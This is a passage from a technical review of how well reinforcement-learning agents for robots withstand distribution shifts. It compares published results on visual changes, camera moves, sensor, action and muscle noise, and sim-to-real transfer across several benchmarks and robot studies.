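- **Policy implementation:** the same network picks actions differently, for example because the robot's computer rounds its numbers more coarsely.
- **Transition dynamics:** the same action in the same state leads somewhere else.
- **Reward mechanism:** the same step earns a different reward.

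Only a change in the mechanism counts as a shift. For example, obstacles that move one cell per step by a fixed rule keep producing new observations, but this isn't a shift because the rule stays the same.

Wibowo and colleagues used these headings to reanalyse the results that Yuan and colleagues had published for RL-ViGen. On Adroit, a set of tasks for a simulated robot hand, the scores are success rates in percent:

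| Method | Clean | Hard video | Loss | Hard camera change | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE-G | 86 | 56 | 35% | 16 | 81% |
| SGQN | 89 | 32 | 64% | 51 | 43% |
| SRM | 67 | 34 | 49% | 13 | 81% |
| SVEA | 51 | 20 | 61% | 9.9 | 81% |
| VRL3 | 90 | 1.2 | 99% | 22 | 76% |

PIE-G performs best with the videos but badly with camera changes, where SGQN performs best. SGQN loses most of its success with the videos.

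The clean scores are again estimates from published learning curves. The reversal between PIE-G and SGQN doesn't depend on them, since it also appears in the raw success rates, which were 56 against 32 with videos and 16 against 51 with the camera change. It could still reflect variation between training runs, because Wibowo and colleagues did not test any difference for statistical significance.

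Even the relative difficulty of colour and camera changes differs between benchmarks. Agents that Stone and colleagues trained on clean images tolerated new colours better than camera changes. On Adroit, however, VRL3's success rate falls from 90% to 61% with the easy camera change and to zero with the easy colour changes.

A method can also do well on one test and badly on another in the same category. New weather and new road layouts in the driving simulator both count as changes to the starting state, but SVEA scored 98 in the easy weather, slightly above its clean score of about 90, and only 3.3 on the new roads.

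The clearest case of robustness that does not transfer comes from Robosuite's robot-arm tasks. When the background's appearance changes, PIE-G loses 30% of its return and DrQ loses 88%. When the arm is replaced with a different model from the one used in training, PIE-G loses 76% and DrQ loses 78%, so PIE-G's advantage almost disappears.

Wibowo and colleagues also ran their own experiment in which agents searched for a goal on a 30-by-30 grid while seeing only the cells around them. After 250 of 400 episodes, one mechanism changed and the agents kept learning. When the view shifted by one cell in each direction, DQN's average success rate fell from 96% before the change to 44% after it, while PPO's went from 73% to 76%. When the obstacles began to move, DQN's fell only to 80% and PPO's fell to 46%. PPO was still improving when the changes came, so its result with the shifted view overstates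 its robustness, and scores varied considerably across the five runs.

These averages include relearning, so they don't measure how well the agents coped at first. The study's separate score for immediate impact is uninformative here because Wibowo and colleagues calculated it from a moving average over 50 episodes, which a single new episode can change by at most 0.02.

### Is a moving background a change in the dynamics?

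Wibowo and colleagues classify visual changes partly by when they happen. They assign a background that stays fixed for the episode to the starting state, a moving background to the transition dynamics, and a moved camera to the observation mechanism. This makes sense if the state s includes the scenery, such as the current frame of a background video, because a different video then means a different rule for producing the next state s′.

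In the exogenous block model of Efroni and colleagues, the same videos belong to the irrelevant part, ξ. Ortiz and colleagues also put the robot's colour and the camera viewpoint in ξ.

The two classifications are compatible, because ξ has dynamics of its own, separate from those of the relevant part s. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* also gives each part its own starting distribution. Writing the transition functions as T_s and T_ξ separates changes that Wibowo and colleagues group together:

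| Change | Heading in Wibowo and colleagues' taxonomy | What changes in the exogenous block model |
|---|---|---|
| New still background | Starting state | The starting distribution of ξ |
| New video background | Transition dynamics | T_ξ, and usually the starting distribution of ξ |
| Slippery floor or weaker motors | Transition dynamics | T_s |
| Moved camera, fixed for the episode | Observation mechanism | The starting distribution of ξ |

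The choice affects what a robustness claim seems to cover. Using their taxonomy's terms, Wibowo and colleagues conclude that PIE-G holds up comparatively well on Adroit as changes to the starting state and transition dynamics become harder. The video test changed T_ξ but not the hand's physics, so it doesn't show that PIE-G can manage a heavier object or a weaker motor, as someone who takes "transition dynamics" to mean physics would expect. The new robot arm in Robosuite did change T_s, along with the arm's appearance, and PIE-G lost 76% of its return.

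The exogenous block model can mislead in the opposite direction. PIE-G lost 81% with the hard camera change, which alters the image of the hand itself, but a claim that PIE-G "ignores irrelevant input" would appear to cover the camera as well as the background. The separate heading for cameras fits this result better.

The definition of the state affects which tests appear to be missing from the literature. Wibowo and colleagues mapped 11 selected studies and found none that tested a change to the observation mechanism. One of those studies changed the background colours in a cart-pole task and a racing task. If the state includes only the cart and pole, changing the background produces a different image of the same state, so the study did test the observation mechanism.

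A claim such as "new driving videos behind the robot, with the same camera and physics" avoids the problem because it covers the same conditions under either classification.

### Noise in readings, actions and muscles

Testing the same policies under different kinds of noise gives more direct evidence. Ou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MSK-Bench*, simulate a human body with 416 muscles and train a separate policy for each of 22 tasks, from standing to climbing stairs. They then test every policy in three ways:

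- Gaussian noise added to the readings, with σ up to 0.10.
- Gaussian noise added to the actions, with σ up to 0.20.
- A random change in the strength of each muscle, by up to 20%, which stays fixed for the episode.

Some policies are nearly immune to one disturbance and fail completely under another. These are success rates in percent. (DynSyn-SAC and DepRL are methods designed for bodies with many muscles.)

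| Policy | No disturbance | Readings, σ = 0.02 | Readings, σ = 0.10 | Actions, σ = 0.20 | Muscles, up to 10% | Muscles, up to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, standing | 100 | 0 | 0 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| DepRL, standing | 94–100 | 12 | 0 | 98 | 28 | 4 |
| DynSyn-SAC, running | 96 | 94 | 80 | 68 | 2 | 0 |
| DynSyn-SAC, walking between poles | 96–98 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 94 | 16 |

SAC's standing policy would look almost perfectly robust in a study that tested only noise in actions and muscles. DynSyn-SAC's running policy has nearly the opposite pattern of weaknesses. The pattern also depends on the task, since DynSyn-SAC tolerates noisy readings when running but fails at once with them when walking between poles.

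The policies must be reacting badly to small errors at σ = 0.02, because the noise removes too little information to explain the collapse. It acts on normalised readings, so it is probably about 2% of each reading's usual spread, and a noisy reading leaves only about 2% of the original uncertainty about the true value. The policies also receive the length, velocity, force and activation of every muscle, 1,664 numbers in all, so tiny errors in many inputs can affect each action.

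The one-reading model shows why resistance to noisy actions need not bring resistance to noisy readings. A fresh error in each action pushes the body at random. If these errors have standard deviation η and the readings are exact, the typical displacement is 1.15η for the gentle controller (k = 0.5) and 1.01η for the strong one (k = 0.9). With noisy readings, the gentle controller did better, at 0.58σ against 0.90σ. Reacting strongly corrects more of the displacement caused by action errors, but it also passes more of the reading errors into the actions. Training an agent to handle one kind of noise may therefore make it worse at handling the other.

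SAC's standing policy fits this account of strong reactions. DynSyn-SAC's running policy might instead depend little on its readings, like the open-loop oscillators of Raffin and colleagues. Sensor noise didn't affect those oscillators, but random pushes did. Replaying the running policy's recorded actions would test this.

Averaged over all the tasks, the best method depends on the disturbance. Ou and colleagues score robustness by the area under the curve of success against noise strength, on a scale from 0 to 100:

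| Disturbance | DynSyn-SAC | DepRL | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 46.7 | 53.1 | 15.4 | 3.1 |
| Readings | 43.4 | 38.1 | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| Muscle strength | 34.8 | 39.8 | 14.5 | 2.9 |

DepRL leads with noisy actions and altered muscles, while DynSyn-SAC leads with noisy readings. These areas are absolute, so they reflect skill as well as robustness. SAC's areas are low largely because it solves few of the tasks at all. PPO's areas come almost entirely from chin-ups, where it succeeded 64% of the time with exact readings and 72% at σ = 0.10, probably because the task needs little feedback. The scores are point estimates, and Ou and colleagues warn against treating them as proof that one method is statistically better.

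### Evidence from physical robots

The experiment in which Grooten and colleagues played videos behind a target for a UR5 robot arm allows a rough comparison with simulation, because they tested the same four methods in both. One is their own method, MaDi, which adds a small network that dims each pixel by a learned amount. This network learns from the critic's error alone, without anyone labelling which pixels matter. The simulation scores are average returns over six Control Suite tasks with easy video backgrounds, and the arm scores are rewards per step at the end of an episode:

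| Method | Simulation, videos | Arm, plain screen | Arm, videos | Loss on the arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 563 | 1.38 | 0.32 | 77% |
| RAD | 698 | 1.32 | 0.24 | 82% |
| SVEA | 845 | 1.18 | 0.47 | 60% |
| MaDi | 863 | 1.95 | 0.74 | 62% |

SVEA and MaDi, which both blend photographs into their training images, performed best with video backgrounds, both in simulation and on the robot arm. RAD outperformed SAC in simulation but not on the arm. MaDi outperformed SVEA on the arm because it was already better with a plain screen, and the videos reduced both methods' performance by about the same proportion.

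A comparison of four methods on one physical task is modest evidence that rankings from simulation also hold on real hardware. The agents also learned on the arm itself, so the experiment doesn't show whether robustness acquired in simulation transfers to a real robot.

*Proprioception-Anchored Cross-Modal Pretraining for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Contact-Rich Assembly* (2026) tests this with policies moved from simulation to a real robot that fits gears together. Each policy had 20 trials in the normal set-up and 20 with each of four changes: different lighting, a new background, a camera moved 2 cm sideways, and a constant 2-newton error in the force sensor.

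A PPO policy based on position estimates succeeded in 90% of the normal trials and 10% of those with the moved camera. Moving the camera probably added the same error to every position estimate. Another method, AugInsert, also succeeded in 90% of the normal trials, but its success fell to 50% with the new lighting and 35% with the force error. Both policies thus had serious weaknesses that only particular tests exposed.

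The same experiment includes the best evidence that robustness can be broad. PACE, the new method tested there, kept 100% success with the lighting and background changes and 90% with the other two. PACE is trained partly to reconstruct hidden portions of its input. Without that objective, it lost 20 to 30 percentage points under each of the four changes, so a single training objective seems to have helped against all of them.

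Many real-robot comparisons are too small to settle such questions. *Ego Guidance* (2026) compares two policies that learned from recordings. Under changed lighting, its own policy succeeded more often than the alternative at moving a cucumber (9 successes to 7) but less often at handing over a flower (2 to 5). With ten trials each, both differences could easily be due to chance.

Simulation can predict overall real-world success well. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compares simulated scores for picking up objects with results from 752 real picking tasks. The correlation is 0.96 for the scores and 0.98 for the policy rankings. The correlations for opening and closing tasks are also positive but less certain.

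Even when overall success rates in simulation and reality are highly correlated, simulation may not predict the damage from a disturbance. Suppose policy X succeeds 80% of the time and policy Y 60%, both in simulation and in reality. Dim lighting could cut X to 40% and Y to 50% in simulation, but X to 70% and Y to 20% in reality. Someone using the simulated results to choose a policy for dim lighting would then choose Y, even though X works better there in reality.

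Evidence on particular disturbances is mixed. In the simulated tests of *RoboLab* (2026), general-purpose robot policies kept 90% to 100% success under new shadows, colour temperatures and 500-fold changes in light intensity, but they usually needed the wrist camera close to its normal position. On the real gear-fitting robot, a small camera shift could also be ruinous, and lighting could do serious harm, as it did to AugInsert. The lighting results come from different policies and tasks, so they don't contradict each other, but success under simulated lighting is not enough to trust a policy under real lighting.

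A more direct check would apply the same disturbance to the same policies in simulation and on the robot, then compare the drops in performance. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) does this for lighting, with 20 normal and 20 dimmed trials per task on the robot. In both settings, software dims the camera images by multiplying them by 0.5. This keeps the disturbance identical but omits the new shadows and reflections that changing the lamp would produce. The study also rotates the main camera by up to 30 degrees, but only in simulation.

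Real-robot tests that change one thing at a time may also underestimate how much performance a robot loses in a new building. *RoboSnap* (2026) applies six changes separately, including lighting, table texture and camera position, so that experimenters can trace any loss to its cause, but a robot that moves to another room may face all six at once.
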